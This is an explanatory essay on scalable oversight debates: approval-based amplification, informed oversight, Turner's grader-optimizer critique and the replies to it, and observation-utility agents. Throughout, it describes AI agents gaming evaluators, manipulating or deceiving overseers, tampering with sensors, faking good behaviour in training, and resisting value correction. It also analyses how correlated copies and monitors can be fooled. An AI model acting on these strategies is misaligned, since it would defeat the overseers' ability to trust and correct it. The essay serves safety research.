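In approval-based amplification, the agent offers an answer and learns to get the highest rating from the human and the copies. In the limit, this produces a tree in which people alternate with models. Each model is trained to maximize the approval of a person who consults an older model, which was itself trained to maximize the approval of a person consulting a still older one. Hubinger thinks it would be quite difficult to guarantee that such a tree is safe, because any of the models may game its ratings. The training also directly rewards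 a model for fooling the human, which could lead it to hide facts from her, or to hide its own workings if she inspects them.

Approval also has advantages. If people recognise good ideas more easily than they produce them, a model that seeks approval can contribute ideas that no person would have thought of. Approval may also teach a model faster than imitation does. But the model can also contribute bad ideas that people find convincing. People will soon notice if such an idea fails its first test, but if the failure takes years to appear, approval-based training will look better than it is.

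An approval-directed agent belongs to this more exposed kind. Hubinger describes a way to recover HCH from approval, in which the human rates an answer by how close it is to what she would have done before seeing it. The engineer would first write her own plan with her assistants' help, then rate the agent's plan by how closely it resembles hers. This gives the agent little opportunity to persuade her, but she also loses most of the benefit of recognising a good plan that she couldn't have written.

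Hubinger pairs approval-based amplification with a form of worst-case training. Besides giving ratings, the amplified overseer estimates the risk of catastrophic behaviour, and training reduces that risk.

### Why the overseer might stay ahead

Hugh has much more time for each decision than Arthur does, and he can have a hundred copies of Arthur review a decision that one copy made. The review can therefore involve far more thought than the decision did, even if each reviewer is only as intelligent as Arthur.

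The argument works like a mathematical induction. The base case is an agent that an unaided person can oversee, and the inductive step is the claim that each round preserves good behaviour, so the gap between the trusted agent and the new one stays small. But the rounds have to be very reliable. If each has an independent 1% chance of producing an agent that misleads its overseer, the chance of at least one failure in fifty rounds is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. The base case is also open to dispute, since the learning system needed for even the first round might be powerful enough to develop aims of its own.

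Christiano defended a version of the argument in December 2022, in a written discussion with Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture. In his simplified account, developers randomly sample a planning AI's decisions, and people evaluate them with help from AI assistants. Suppose they do this well enough that any action the planner knows people would reject on reflection gets a low score. The scores then rank actions by how good they are as far as the planner can tell, and training favours a planner that tries to choose good actions.

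Christiano said the account could fail if the evaluations weren't good enough, or if the planner behaved well during training only so that it could pursue other aims later. He offered the assistants as a remedy for poor evaluations, not for this kind of deception.

Alfour proposed a case in which the human and an assistant called the supervisor can judge plans only up to a day ahead. The planner learns to avoid plans that go wrong within a day. It then learns to plan years ahead and recommends a plan that will end badly much later, which the human and supervisor approve. Christiano asked how the planner could have gained this foresight without the supervisor gaining it too.

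In the design he had in mind, the planner and the supervisor are two outputs of the same neural network. They learn from the same episodes and see the same data, so if the planner consults a calculator, the supervisor sees the result. With the supervisor's help, people score the planner's plans and the supervisor's answers to questions, such as what will happen to the temperature of a room if someone turns on a machine. Training shapes the network's internal workings for both jobs, so if the planner discovers a better way to make predictions, that could also help the supervisor.

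Alfour suggested that the planner might learn through contact with the world, for example by trying ten learning techniques from the internet until one worked. Christiano replied that this didn't explain why the planner would use the technique against people while the supervisor failed to use it to understand the planner's proposals. He was right to ask for a mechanism, because an overseer doesn't automatically fall behind when the agent improves, at least when both are parts of one network.

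Alfour also worried that the planner would gradually become part of a larger system of tools and other AIs that nobody knew how to align. Christiano thought this only postponed the explanation. If aligning an AI is hard only because it will build another AI that is hard to align, he argued, there must still be some reason why the later one is hard. He accepted that a close connection with outside tools might create its own problems, and wanted to see concrete examples.

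Christiano's work on *universality* states the condition that the overseer has to meet. If an agent correctly predicts the overseer's ratings and chooses action a₁ over action a₂, then the overseer would rate a₁ higher. People who have good reason to trust the overseer's judgment over the agent's in every case should therefore also believe that a₁ is better. More time or more copies help only if they give people that reason. The overseer has to take account of everything relevant that the agent knows, including about the overseer's own weaknesses.

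### When copies make the same mistakes

Suppose the engineer asks three copies whether a plan is safe and accepts the majority's answer. Each copy approves 10% of unsafe plans. If their errors are independent, the chance that exactly two approve an unsafe plan is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 0.027, and the chance that all three do is 0.1³ = 0.001. The majority therefore approves only 2.8% of unsafe plans.

But the copies come from the same model, so they may well make the same mistakes. If every plan that fools one copy fools all three, the majority still errs 10% of the time. In an intermediate case, 5% of unsafe plans fool every copy, and each copy errs independently on about 5.3% of the rest. Each copy still errs 10% of the time overall, but the majority errs 5.8% of the time.

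| How the copies err on unsafe plans | One copy | Majority of three | Majority of a very large number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 10% | 2.8% | almost 0% |
| Half of each copy's errors shared by all | 10% | 5.8% | 5% |
| All errors shared | 10% | 10% | 10% |

These figures apply to unsafe plans that nobody chose for their effect on the copies. An agent that knows which plans fool every copy can propose one, and the majority will approve it however many copies vote. Independent errors are much harder to exploit deliberately, though about 28 of every thousand unsafe plans an agent submits would still pass on average. Amplification therefore reduces ordinary errors much more reliably than it protects against adversarial inputs.

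Giving the copies different tasks should help more than asking them all the same question. A copy assigned to find faults may notice something that a copy judging the whole plan would miss. Christiano's concrete version relies on this, with the operator using other approval-directed agents to identify possible faults in a proposal and decide how serious they are. He calls some attacks recoverable, such as a lie that another agent can expose in a rebuttal. A threat to the operator is not recoverable, nor is an attack on her computer that registers her approval before she can consult anyone.

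For a while, Christiano also recommended "watchdogs", slightly less intelligent filters that would screen the agents' messages before the operator saw them. He later dropped the idea because the more capable agents might implicitly communicate with the filter, in which case the filter's limited intelligence would not guarantee anything.

### Knowledge the overseer can't extract

An overseer can do more thinking than the agent and still miss the most important argument against a plan. Training may give the agent millions of attempts at finding plans that win approval, while each review covers only one plan. Specialised critics reduce this advantage because they can also practise over millions of reviews. But a critic gets little credit for an argument that the human can't follow, so it learns to report only the faults she can recognise.

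Christiano uses the term *informed oversight* for the general problem of giving the overseer everything the agent knows that is relevant to the action under review. An overseer can see the same data as the agent and still lack this knowledge. For example, a security officer could inspect every bit that passes between two computers and miss an attack because they don't know what the bits do.

The overseer could give a low rating to anything she doesn't understand. This rule is sensible when the stakes are high, but it limits what the AI can do. Christiano has described an AI that recommends a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with an incomprehensible argument about physics. People can approve the design and see whether the consequences are good, or refuse and permanently rule out a large range of possible actions. Developers who always refuse may fall behind others who let their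 systems act on such arguments.

In a related case from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a model predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planning algorithm searches for actions that lead to predictions people like. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras so that they show happy people whatever is happening. The model may contain information about the tampering, since it had to account for that to predict the images, but the people who judge the plan see only the images.

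This is also the weak point in Christiano's answer to Alfour. He argued that the supervisor could always report what the planner implicitly believed, so training would settle on another way of answering only if it scored better, but another way may well score better. If people can't see that someone tampered with a camera, a supervisor that tells them what they expect to hear can score as well as an honest one, or better when the truth is hard to believe. Sharing a network with the planner gives the supervisor access to the planner's knowledge but doesn't ensure that the supervisor reports it. Christiano told Alfour that his own research concentrated on the possibility that the planner understands something the supervisor doesn't use in its answers.

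### Yudkowsky's objections

Yudkowsky wrote a detailed criticism of the approach in 2018. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded, published it with Christiano's replies between the paragraphs.

Yudkowsky first argued that a system of aligned parts is not always aligned as a whole. He borrowed the philosopher John Searle's example of a person who knows no Chinese but produces good answers in it by following written instructions for manipulating symbols. That person can't use the conversation to order the food he likes, because he doesn't understand what the symbols mean. Similarly, thousands of well-meaning assistants might each spend a day on a fragment of a problem and together run a program that none of them understands, so their good intentions would have no influence on what the program did.

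Christiano replied that he wasn't assuming good parts make a good whole. He thinks misalignment comes from specific optimization pressures. His plan was to start with weak agents that don't do any problematic optimization internally, combine them in a way that adds ability without introducing any, and repeat. He agreed that the original problem would return if the combined system did unaligned optimization.

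Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about how much such a system could achieve. Yudkowsky imagined assistants who start with arithmetic, learn algebra by evening and stop working after a day. He couldn't see how any number of them would invent Hessian-free optimization, a method of training neural networks that requires calculus, unless they were running a more intelligent program without understanding it. Christiano thought the real disagreement was about whether people can break difficult thinking into small pieces, and he proposed settling it with experiments on simple tasks.

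Yudkowsky also compared amplification with AlphaGo, a program that improved at the board game Go by learning from its own longer searches. AlphaGo had an outside standard, because the rules of Go determine who has won, but the only standard for an amplified human is what he would conclude with more thought. Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting a human think for an arbitrarily long time, but he expected people to reach good enough answers eventually. Even if he is right, amplification won't correct mistakes that people would still make after long reflection.

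Yudkowsky's objection to approval matters most here. If developers trained a system to get high approval ratings from people much less smart than it, such as a group with an IQ of 90 who each have one day to think, he would expect it to manipulate them, because people "are not secure systems". Christiano didn't claim that people are secure, but repeated that amplification works only if ability can increase without unaligned optimization.

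Exact imitation seemed more promising to Yudkowsky than approval, because approval can reward a result without excluding hidden additions to it. His example is a program that solves a Rubik's Cube and also uses the computer's memory to transmit mobile-phone signals. A test can show that the program solves the cube, but not that it does nothing else. A perfect imitation of a trustworthy person would add nothing that the person wouldn't. But imitating something perfectly is harder than outperforming it. People are much smarter than pocket calculators, but they need pen and paper to imitate one. An AI that could imitate a person perfectly might therefore be dangerously capable, and an imperfect imitation could have flaws that no human would detect.

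Christiano also estimated how much data developers would need to expose a dishonest imitator. If it copied a human almost perfectly but gave certain harmful messages a probability of one in a million, they would need about seven million samples of a real person's behaviour, each representing a day of thought, to reach odds of 1,000 to 1 against it. He guessed that a better method would need only a small, fixed number of samples for each bad imitator. But by then he had become pessimistic about the underlying plan, which was to train a large collection of imitators and compare their predictions.

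He agreed that perfect imitation wasn't a plausible solution and said he wasn't relying on it. His approach depended on informed oversight, in which a smarter overseer with insight into the agent's thinking would detect harmful side effects. It also depended on other methods to find or rule out the situations in which the agent might behave badly. He said that if Yudkowsky could convince him that either part was impossible, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed.

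Yudkowsky concluded that the scheme couldn't produce an aligned and powerful AI unless its developers already had an aligned superintelligence. Christiano agreed that the difficulties were legitimate but thought most of them applied to other approaches too. That is a reason to keep working on amplification, but it doesn't make an amplified overseer robust.

### Amplified oversight since 2025

Google DeepMind's 2025 paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* calls a closely related goal "amplified oversight". People with AI help should be able to judge an output about as well as they would if they understood all the AI's reasons for producing it. This makes informed oversight part of the goal, whereas in Christiano's scheme it was a separate problem that had to be solved for amplification to work. The definition also allows methods other than building the overseer from copies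 of the agent, such as debate, in which AI systems criticise each other's answers before a human judge.

How far this help can take an overseer is partly an empirical question. In the numerical examples of *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), a chain of successively stronger overseers succeeds less than 52% of the time against a system 400 Elo points above the first overseer. In chess, a player with a 400-point advantage would expect to take about 91% of the points.

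## Turner's charge that approval-directed agents exploit their evaluator

Amplification is meant to keep the overseer ahead of the agent. In 2022, alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that designers shouldn't build agents that an overseer has to stay ahead of. Garrett Baker co-wrote the first version of the argument. Turner names approval-directed agents among the designs to abandon, at least when they choose from a rich set of actions. He also names approval-based amplification, if the trained agent's ultimate aim is a high rating from the amplified overseer.

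### The argument

Turner starts from a design with two parts. An *actor* proposes plans, and a *grader*, his word for an evaluator, scores them. Suppose the designers want diamonds. They find a grader that estimates how many diamonds a plan would produce, and they train the actor until its one aim is to propose plans that the grader scores highly. Turner calls an agent with this aim a *grader-optimizer*. His argument has three premises:

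1. If the training succeeds, the agent is aligned with the scores and not with what they stand for.
2. An agent that wants only high scores looks for whatever produces them, including plans that the evaluator misjudges.
3. No evaluator that people can build will withstand a capable agent's search for such plans.

So a capable enough grader-optimizer will end up with plans that score very well and don't do what the designers wanted.

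The first premise is partly a matter of definition. The agent wants a high value for something like "a smart person's best guess at how many diamonds this plan leads to", and diamonds matter to it only as one way of raising the guess. Turner thinks it is misleading to call this a slightly inaccurate version of wanting diamonds. He compares a person obsessed with pink diamonds to one obsessed with white diamonds. He expects that both would make diamonds if they became superintelligent, whereas a superintelligent AI that wanted high estimates would make none.

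The second premise concerns errors that the agent seeks out, and it also requires that some misjudged plan score higher than every good plan. If a good plan already gets the highest possible score, the agent gains nothing by tricking the evaluator. Turner grants that capping the score might give some good plans full marks, but he expects many bad plans to get full marks too, leaving the agent no reason to prefer the good ones.

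The third premise concerns what people can build. Most of the dispute is about whether it is true and whether it also applies to rival designs.

### Evaluation-child and value-child

Turner illustrates the argument with a mother whose son has been misbehaving at school. In this unrealistic example, she can choose which of two motives to give him. *Evaluation-child* wants to do whatever his mother would rate as working hard and behaving well. *Value-child* wants to work hard and behave well.

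At first the two boys act alike. Evaluation-child plans each day by consulting his mental model of his mother, which predicts the consequences of a plan and adds a mark for hard work to a mark for good behaviour. As he gets to know her better, he learns that she has a crush on the gym teacher, and that plans that keep him near the teacher get a slightly higher mark for no good reason, so he works a little less and spends more time near the teacher. When he is much cleverer, he searches the model for flaws. He might find that if he draws certain scribbles on an unused blackboard and tilts his head 63 degrees to the left, the model returns 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. A superintelligent evaluation-child could find an argument so persuasive that his mother would give the highest possible mark to any plan that contained it.

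Value-child has no use for the scribbles, because they wouldn't help him work. In Turner's example, his friends at school are talking about the video game Fortnite. He predicts that if he stays he will daydream in maths class, so he makes an excuse and walks away. He would probably rate this plan highly if he stopped to rate it, but the high rating would be a side effect of his thinking, not its purpose.

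Turner's evaluation-child exploits a model of his mother, so he doesn't need to interact with her. Christiano's agent Arthur, who acts on predictions of Hugh's ratings, could do the same. Christiano expected that any surplus intelligence in Arthur would just go unused, but in Turner's story the agent uses it to find the overseer's mistakes.

The parable assumes that the mother succeeds in giving each boy exactly the motive she chose. It is meant to show that evaluation-child goes wrong even when she succeeds. But her success is a large assumption in value-child's case, and Turner's critics focus on it.

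### Wanting a score and learning from one

Turner objects to agents that, after training, choose plans because of the scores those plans would get. His objection doesn't extend to using scores in training, since an agent rewarded for touching diamonds may come to like diamonds without ever thinking about reward.

Turner also doesn't object to every agent that compares scores. If he thinks of five things to do with his brother and picks the one that sounds the most fun, he has used an evaluator, but he isn't a grader-optimizer. He would be one if his only goal in life were to find and carry out the plan that he would rate as the most fun. After several readers missed this distinction, he clarified in December 2022 that an agent is a grader-optimizer only if the evaluator's output is the main or only thing it optimizes.

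Two sketches of a man called Bill show the difference. In the first, Bill finds his workshop broken into and his diamonds gone. He considers whether to call the police, whether to spend a few more seconds on other ideas, and whether it's worth wondering where the diamonds went. He constantly evaluates options, but he does so because he wants diamonds. In the second, Bill wants only to believe that he has acquired real diamonds, so he studies psychology and neuroscience to learn how to delude himself better. Turner counts only the second Bill as a grader-optimizer.

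By this standard Arthur seems to qualify, because nothing except the expected rating enters his choice.

### Why Turner doubts that any evaluator would hold

Turner is about 95% confident that nobody will train an evaluator that is secure against actors as intelligent as itself. He is still about 90% confident if the evaluator is reasonably smarter than the actor. These figures are best read as showing how strongly his reasons persuade him, since he did not calculate them.

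One of Turner's reasons is a reply to a common hope about oversight, that checking a plan is easier than thinking of one. He accepts this for plans made in good faith, but not when the planner knows how the evaluator works and designs the plan to compromise it. He suspects that a human evaluator couldn't withstand even a human-level actor who wanted only a high rating, and he sees no reason this would improve if both became more intelligent.

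Turner also points out that simple goals don't seem to help. He thinks a superintelligent actor that searches a large space of real-world plans would exploit its evaluator even if the evaluator only had to judge planting flowers, petting dogs or moving a single strawberry. People often blame the difficulty of alignment on the complexity of human values, but everyone knows what a planted flower is. If the evaluator still fails, the trouble must come from how the designers have arranged the actor and the evaluator.

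A correspondent objected that this proves too much. An evaluator could give 1 to sitting on a chair and chewing gum in one particular way, and 0 to every other plan. An agent that maximized this score would sit down and chew the gum. Turner agreed, and mentioned that Hubinger had made a similar point months before. He narrowed the claim to cases where the designers want a plan they couldn't have specified themselves. An evaluator that only recognises plans from a list makes no errors for an agent to exploit, but it can't identify good plans that aren't on the list. The third premise is therefore about evaluators that are useful as well as robust.

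Turner considers several ways to make the agent search less greedily. One is to *satisfice*, or take any plan that scores above some threshold. He replies that a random plan from above the threshold may be no safer, because a trick that takes fewer steps appears in more plans. Suppose a plan has 20 steps with ten options at each step. If talking the mother into a top rating fixes 12 of the steps, 10⁸ plans contain that trick. If building an AI to do the talking fixes only eight, 10¹² plans contain it. A random draw is then ten thousand times as likely to pick a plan that builds the AI, which is the more dangerous trick. The numbers are only illustrative, and the conclusion depends on Turner's assumption that launching such an AI takes fewer steps than persuading her directly.

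An agent could also *quantilize*, which means drawing at random from the best-scoring fraction of some ordinary distribution of plans. Turner asks which distribution and what fraction, and doubts that any fraction would consist mostly of good plans if the distribution covered all plans equally. This argument doesn't rule out a distribution based on what people actually do. Another suggestion is to penalize the actor for thinking about the evaluator's weaknesses, which comes close to Christiano's internal approval-direction. Turner answers that something would have to read the actor's thoughts, and that it might have exploitable weaknesses too.

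These replies rest on what alignment researchers call the *non-adversarial principle*. Under this principle, designers should not run a computation that is trying to hurt them, even if they expect to stop it, because at best they are wasting computing power. The standard comparison is a toaster with a small refrigerator inside to cool the toast. Similarly, a grader-optimizer spends effort on fooling the evaluator, which has to spend effort on not being fooled. Turner concludes that using more evaluators, or smarter ones, only escalates the conflict.

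### Values that don't have to be robust

Turner instead recommends a *values-executor*, an agent that cares about the thing itself and not about anyone's evaluation of it. Value-child is an example. The idea comes from shard theory, an account of motivation that Turner developed with Quintin Pope. In shard theory, a value is a collection of learned influences on decisions, each active only in some situations.

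Someone who values candy may have thousands of these influences. One makes him reach for candy when he sees it, another makes him plan a trip to the shop when he is hungry, and a third makes him salivate when he hears the word. If he lost the third, he would still value candy and get plenty of it. An evaluator that an agent maximizes over every possible plan is much more fragile, because greatly overrating a single plan can decide what the agent does. According to Turner, values can be imperfect because they direct the agent's search for plans, so nothing inside the agent is searching for their weak points.

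He also expects a reflective values-executor to protect itself from the worst mistakes. For example, an AI that values diamonds could spend its time simulating a malicious superintelligence that would convince it that some plan yields endless diamonds. The AI can predict that doing so would lead to a false belief and few diamonds, so it works on its manufacturing methods instead. A grader-optimizer would pursue anything that raised its score so much.

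One commenter replied that value-child could still harm himself. He might read some popular neuroscience, conclude that brain surgery would make him more hard-working, and get a friend to operate on him. Turner accepted this, but claims that value-child can only stumble on a plan he overrates, while evaluation-child looks for such plans. In the terms used earlier, a values-executor is still exposed to errors found by selection, but it doesn't seek them out. This is an improvement, though its size depends on how widely the values-executor itself comes to search.

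In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, Turner generalizes this into the claim that robust grading is "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural". He finds it easy to describe plausible ways of training a good agent without an evaluator that is right about everything. His own proposal for diamonds is to take a model that already knows a lot about the world and reward it when it collects diamonds. He admits that this leaves open questions, but if the early training works, the agent will have its own reasons not to deceive itself, and the designers won't need to grade every plan it could think of.

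### Shah's objection that values can also be wrong

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, thought the argument important but rejected its conclusion. He agreed that an agent which searches many plans for the highest score will favour plans that the evaluator overrates. But he argued that Turner also has to consider what happens when the mother doesn't quite succeed, if he is to show that designers should prefer value-child. Shah gave the example of *almost-value-child*, who values doing challenging things that require hard work, and so enrols in harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades.

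Shah argued that any useful AI has to choose its plans by a demanding standard, and that every serious proposal gets this standard from people somehow. The agent may then optimize something slightly different from what those people meant, because of an error in the evaluator if it is a grader-optimizer, or in its values if it is a values-executor. He thought Turner had described the first danger but not the second.

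Turner answered that values don't have to be perfect. He suggested that an AI with Shah's present values would do about as well as one with the values Shah would reach after ideal reflection. Shah accepted that this gap is small, but he worried about the gap between a person's values and whatever training puts into the AI. If the trainers reward a plan that produces pictures of diamonds because they mistake the pictures for real stones, the agent may learn to value pictures. Or they may reward the thought "this will make pretty, transparent rocks", which happened to lead to diamonds in training, and the agent may later fill the universe with clear quartz. Losing one candy-related habit is harmless, but a value aimed at the wrong thing is harmful because the agent uses all its abilities to pursue it.

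Shah also didn't accept that an imperfect evaluator is bound to fail. He argued that it can have errors as long as the agent it evaluates can't exploit them. This doesn't contradict Turner's strongest statements, which concern agents of unlimited ability, but it changes the designers' task to building an evaluator that keeps up with a particular agent. Shah thought a good evaluator would help by rejecting plans that made the agent much more intelligent without improving the evaluator to match.

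Shah also thought the evaluator should see more than the finished plan. Someone reading a proposal to synthesize a certain DNA sequence and release it in a pond would learn almost nothing about its purpose. Turner had suggested that a values-executor has an advantage because it judges a plan with the same knowledge it used to produce it. Shah agreed, and said that giving an outside evaluator this knowledge is the problem of informed oversight. But he expected trainers to face the same problem when they instil values, as they do with the pictures of diamonds.

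Turner's other reassurance was that realistic agents consider only a handful of plans. Shah didn't find this comforting by itself, because some process has to generate those two or three plans. If that process is powerful, the designers have to ask what it was selecting for, and if it is weak, the agent probably isn't very capable.

### Where the conflict is

Much of the debate that followed was about the non-adversarial principle. A commenter who sided with Turner wrote that a grader-optimizer works against its own interests, so even the agent should reject the design if it thought about it. Shah gave the counterexample of AIXI, the theoretical reward maximizer that Christiano had compared with Arthur. Ignoring its reward wouldn't serve AIXI's interests better, because reward is all it wants. The second Bill isn't at odds with himself either. He wants to believe that he has diamonds, and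 he may plan very carefully to get that belief. The commenter conceded that he had claimed too much.

There is a conflict only if we include the people who wanted diamonds. Shah argued that we should then include them on both sides, but Turner compares a whole system, including its people, to an agent alone. People who build a values-executor also work hard to make its values match theirs, and if they fail, it will pursue plans that rank high by its values and low by theirs.

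Steven Byrnes independently made the same objection as Shah. Suppose a programmer wants "diamonds, as understood by me". A values-executor pursues diamonds as the AI understands them, and a grader-optimizer pursues diamonds as the grader understands them. If either understanding differs from the programmer's, the programmer will think the AI is exploiting an edge case, while the AI will think it has found a clever way to make diamonds. Byrnes wrote that "the conflict is still there" with a values-executor, but it is easy to miss if we forget about the programmer.

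Turner had a partial answer to this sort of objection. If he likes latte and his child likes mocha, the child simply wants mocha and isn't searching for drinks that the father overrates or dislikes. Similarly, an AI that wanted paperclips could be disastrous for people because it would take resources they need, not because it was looking for flaws in their judgment. This is a fair description of the AI's motives, but the programmer gets no diamonds whether the AI is exploiting those flaws or simply wants something else.

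Part of Turner's contrast still holds, since the two designs fail under different conditions. A values-executor goes wrong if the designers instil the wrong value, but a grader-optimizer can go wrong even if they instil exactly the aim they intended, because the evaluator may have exploitable errors. The commenter on Turner's side counted what has to go right in each design. A values-executor only has to decide by the right consideration, such as how many diamonds a plan will make. A grader-optimizer has to decide by the evaluator's verdict, and that verdict also has to be sound on anything the agent can propose.

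### One difficulty or two

Another participant expressed this as a sum. Let d₁ be the difficulty of getting the intended aim into an agent and d₂ the difficulty of making an evaluator that the agent can't exploit. The total difficulty is d₁ for a values-executor and d₁ + d₂ for a grader-optimizer, so the grader-optimizer can't be easier if neither term is negative.

Shah didn't dispute the addition. He argued that d₂ is close to zero for anyone who has already dealt with d₁, in two steps:

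1. To instil the right values, trainers have to evaluate the agent's plans accurately. Otherwise they will sometimes reward plans that it chose for the wrong reasons.
2. If they can evaluate its plans accurately, they have a robust evaluator.

Shah argued that anyone who can build a good values-executor can also build a safe grader-optimizer. He called the argument loose and noted a weakness in it, which is that evaluation that is 80% of the way there might be enough to instil values, while a grader-optimizer might need more than 99%.

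That gap could well matter. Trainers score only the plans that come up in training, and a few wrong scores among thousands may do little harm. But a grader-optimizer's evaluator has to stay robust for as long as the agent runs.

Shah replied to part of this that a values-executor isn't permanently safe once training ends, because it too may grow more intelligent and change. If people could edit their own brains, he thought, several of them would be careless enough to destroy themselves. An AI with good values would need to reflect on those values and think ahead about changes to itself, and an evaluator could require the same caution of a grader-optimizer. This reduces the difference between the two designs but doesn't remove it, because good values give a values-executor a motive to be careful, while a grader-optimizer is careful only as long as carefulness scores better than every available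 trick.

Shah and the commenter moved closer to agreement. Both thought the underlying task might be to understand why an AI favours a plan, by reading its reasoning or its internal workings. People could then trust some plans whose consequences they couldn't predict, and Shah was happy to call that accurate evaluation. The commenter still preferred values-executors. He asked why people who could read an AI's motives that well wouldn't use the ability to give it the right ones, instead of restraining an AI that wants to deceive them.

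Shah answered that people don't yet know what they want an AI to value, and that an evaluator doesn't have to settle this in advance. If it's unclear whether diamonds or sapphires are better, the evaluator can give the highest score to a plan that helps people find out. Shah would have chosen the grader-optimizer if forced to pick between the two designs, though he suspected that some third kind was best.

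### What counts as a grader-optimizer

Turner tried to show what he meant by sketching a program for an agent that values diamonds:

1. Start with the plan of doing nothing, predict its consequences, and let the agent's diamond value score them.
2. Generate five possible changes to the plan.
3. Adopt the first change that raises the score, and go back to step 2.
4. When no change raises the score, carry out the plan.

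This surprised Shah, who would have expected Turner to call such a program a grader-optimizer, because it changes a plan only to get a higher score from a component that judges predicted consequences. He asked what would have to change to make the program unacceptable if it is acceptable now.

Turner first said that the agent would have to score plans by how highly its diamond value would score them, instead of by diamonds. He later apologised for leaving out half of the answer, which is that step 2 would change too, because training shapes both how the agent thinks of plans and how it judges them. An agent rewarded in training for diamonds will tend to think of plans about diamonds, while one rewarded for high output from a diamond evaluator will have learned tricks for that evaluator and may well think of studying how it works. Turner applied the same reasoning to approval-directed agents,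 with the overseer's approval in place of the diamond evaluator.

Shah agreed that an agent's training history matters. But he replied that if a design's safety depends on that history, Turner had to explain how designers would produce a good one, which the comparison between the two kinds of agent had left out. Shah still had no definition that included approval-directed agents and excluded Turner's program. Under his closest attempt, whether approval-directed agents qualified depended on details not yet supplied.

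Turner summed up the disagreement by guessing how each of them would rate the difficulties:

| | Agent that wants high scores | Agent that wants the thing itself |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the agent the intended aim | Turner: very, very hard; Shah: hard | Turner: moderate to hard; Shah: hard |
| Getting good results once it has that aim | Turner: extremely hard; Shah: very hard | Turner: hard; Shah: hard |

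Byrnes drew a distinction that explains some of the confusion. Almost any agent does what seems good by its own evaluation, which is nearly a tautology. Only some agents think about their evaluation and try to make it come out high, as a hedonist does with pleasure. Turner's program does only the first, while the second Bill does both. Turner did not disagree.

Arthur is harder to classify. He considers someone else's rating, but whether he exploits it depends on where his options come from. If he compares a few actions suggested by an ordinary planner, he resembles Turner's program with a different score. If he has learned to generate actions by asking what Hugh would overrate, he is evaluation-child. And if he compares every action in a large space, he will find the ones Hugh misjudges even if he isn't looking for them. Christiano's rule for choosing among actions doesn't specify which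 of these Arthur is.

### An agent trained on approval that doesn't want approval

Suppose developers train the bridge-maintenance agent on the engineer's ratings, and it comes to care about sound bridges rather than ratings. Turner's first premise then doesn't apply, because it describes an agent that has learned to seek ratings. The other two premises may still be true, but they create no danger here, because the agent has no interest in plans that merely look good to the engineer.

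Turner accepts this, and even expects it. He told Shah that amplification or debate would probably produce agents with direct goals, and that we "thankfully" won't get grader-optimizers. Shah also thought that most AI systems in the near to medium term would have direct goals. He wanted to use amplified oversight to notice when an agent's values had come out subtly wrong. The charge is therefore much stronger as an objection to designing approval-directed agents than as a prediction about AI systems that learn from human ratings.

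The evaluator's mistakes still matter to the developers, however, because training can reinforce a habit like the appendix trick whatever the agent cares about. They need an evaluator that catches the tricks that occur in training. This is less demanding than being robust against every plan the agent could devise, but it gets harder as the agent becomes more inventive. One commenter on the debate also raised a possibility Christiano had left open, that an agent might behave well in training only to protect some other aim.

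The agent that cares about sound bridges is also no longer approval-directed, so it loses some of the advantages that Christiano claimed for approval-direction. Arthur would let Hugh correct him because Hugh approves of correction, whereas Turner expects value-child to work out how his values might drift and to prevent it. This is good if his mother gave him the right values, but if they are slightly wrong, he will resist her attempts to change them, which is the kind of locked-in mistake that approval-direction was supposed to avoid.

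## Putting the overseer's judgment inside the agent's planning

Whether an agent has a reason to manipulate its overseer depends partly on when the overseer judges. An agent that wants a good rating next month can get one by changing the overseer before then, but an agent that goes by what she would think of its plan today gains nothing by changing her later. Some defenders of approval-direction think this answers the objection that approval-directed agents exploit their evaluators.

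### Which function scores the plan

Alignment researcher Abram Demski's *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018) sets out the distinction, which applies even to agents with no human overseer. Suppose the bridge-maintenance agent has a utility function, a formula that assigns a number to each state of the world, in this case the number of sound bridges in the town. The agent can repair bridges, which would leave 38 sound, or it can edit the file that contains the formula so that the formula always returns 1,000,000. If it spends its time on the file, only 31 bridges will be sound.

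Write w(p) for the state of the world after plan p, U₀ for the function as it stands when the agent chooses, and Uₚ for the function as it will stand after the plan. There are two ways to choose:

- An agent that maximizes the function's output picks the plan with the highest Uₚ(w(p)). Editing gets 1,000,000 and repairing gets 38, so it edits.
- An agent that scores plans with its present function picks the plan with the highest U₀(w(p)). Editing gets 31 and repairing gets 38, so it repairs the bridges.

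Demski calls the first agent's failure the "easy problem of wireheading". The term comes from experiments in which animals pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains through a wire. Standard reinforcement learning agents have this problem because they predict the reward they will receive and try to maximize it. He calls agents of the second kind *observation-utility agents*. They can predict that an edited function would return a huge number, but they don't rate the plan any higher because of it.

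This works because U₀ is about bridges. Suppose U₀ instead measures how satisfied the engineer will be. The agent can then brainwash the engineer into being delighted without changing U₀, because that outcome scores very well under the current function. Demski calls this the "hard problem of wireheading". It arises because the designers have to define how much a person likes a plan, and the agent can usually manipulate whatever measure they choose.

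He presents approval-directed agents as a second use of the technique behind observation-utility agents, with the person instead of the utility function inside the process that chooses among plans. If H₀ is the engineer's judgment today and Hₚ is her judgment after plan p, the agent should maximize H₀(p) instead of the rating that Hₚ will produce. Christiano had already made a similar proposal, which was to define approval as the rating Hugh would give if the action didn't happen.

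### One plan in two designs

Suppose the agent considers two plans. In the first, it spends a month sending the engineer only those reports that make old bridges look durable. Once she believes that most repairs can wait, it submits a cheap schedule that postpones them. In the second, it submits an ordinary schedule now, which she would give 80 out of 100.

| Stage | Agent that seeks a future rating | Agent that uses present judgment |
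|---|---|---|
| Predicting what will happen | She will come to believe the reports and give the cheap schedule 96 | The same |
| Whose judgment it predicts | The engineer in a month's time, after the reports | The engineer as she is today |
| What she is judging | The cheap schedule | The whole plan, including the month of one-sided reports |
| Score of the manipulative plan | 96 | 5 |
| Score of the ordinary schedule | 80 | 80 |
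| What the agent does | Sends the reports | Submits the ordinary schedule |

Both agents work from predictions, so neither has to consult the real engineer. Both predict equally well that the manipulation would succeed. The agent that uses the engineer's present judgment treats that success as a fact about the plan, and today's engineer would rate the plan lower because of it.

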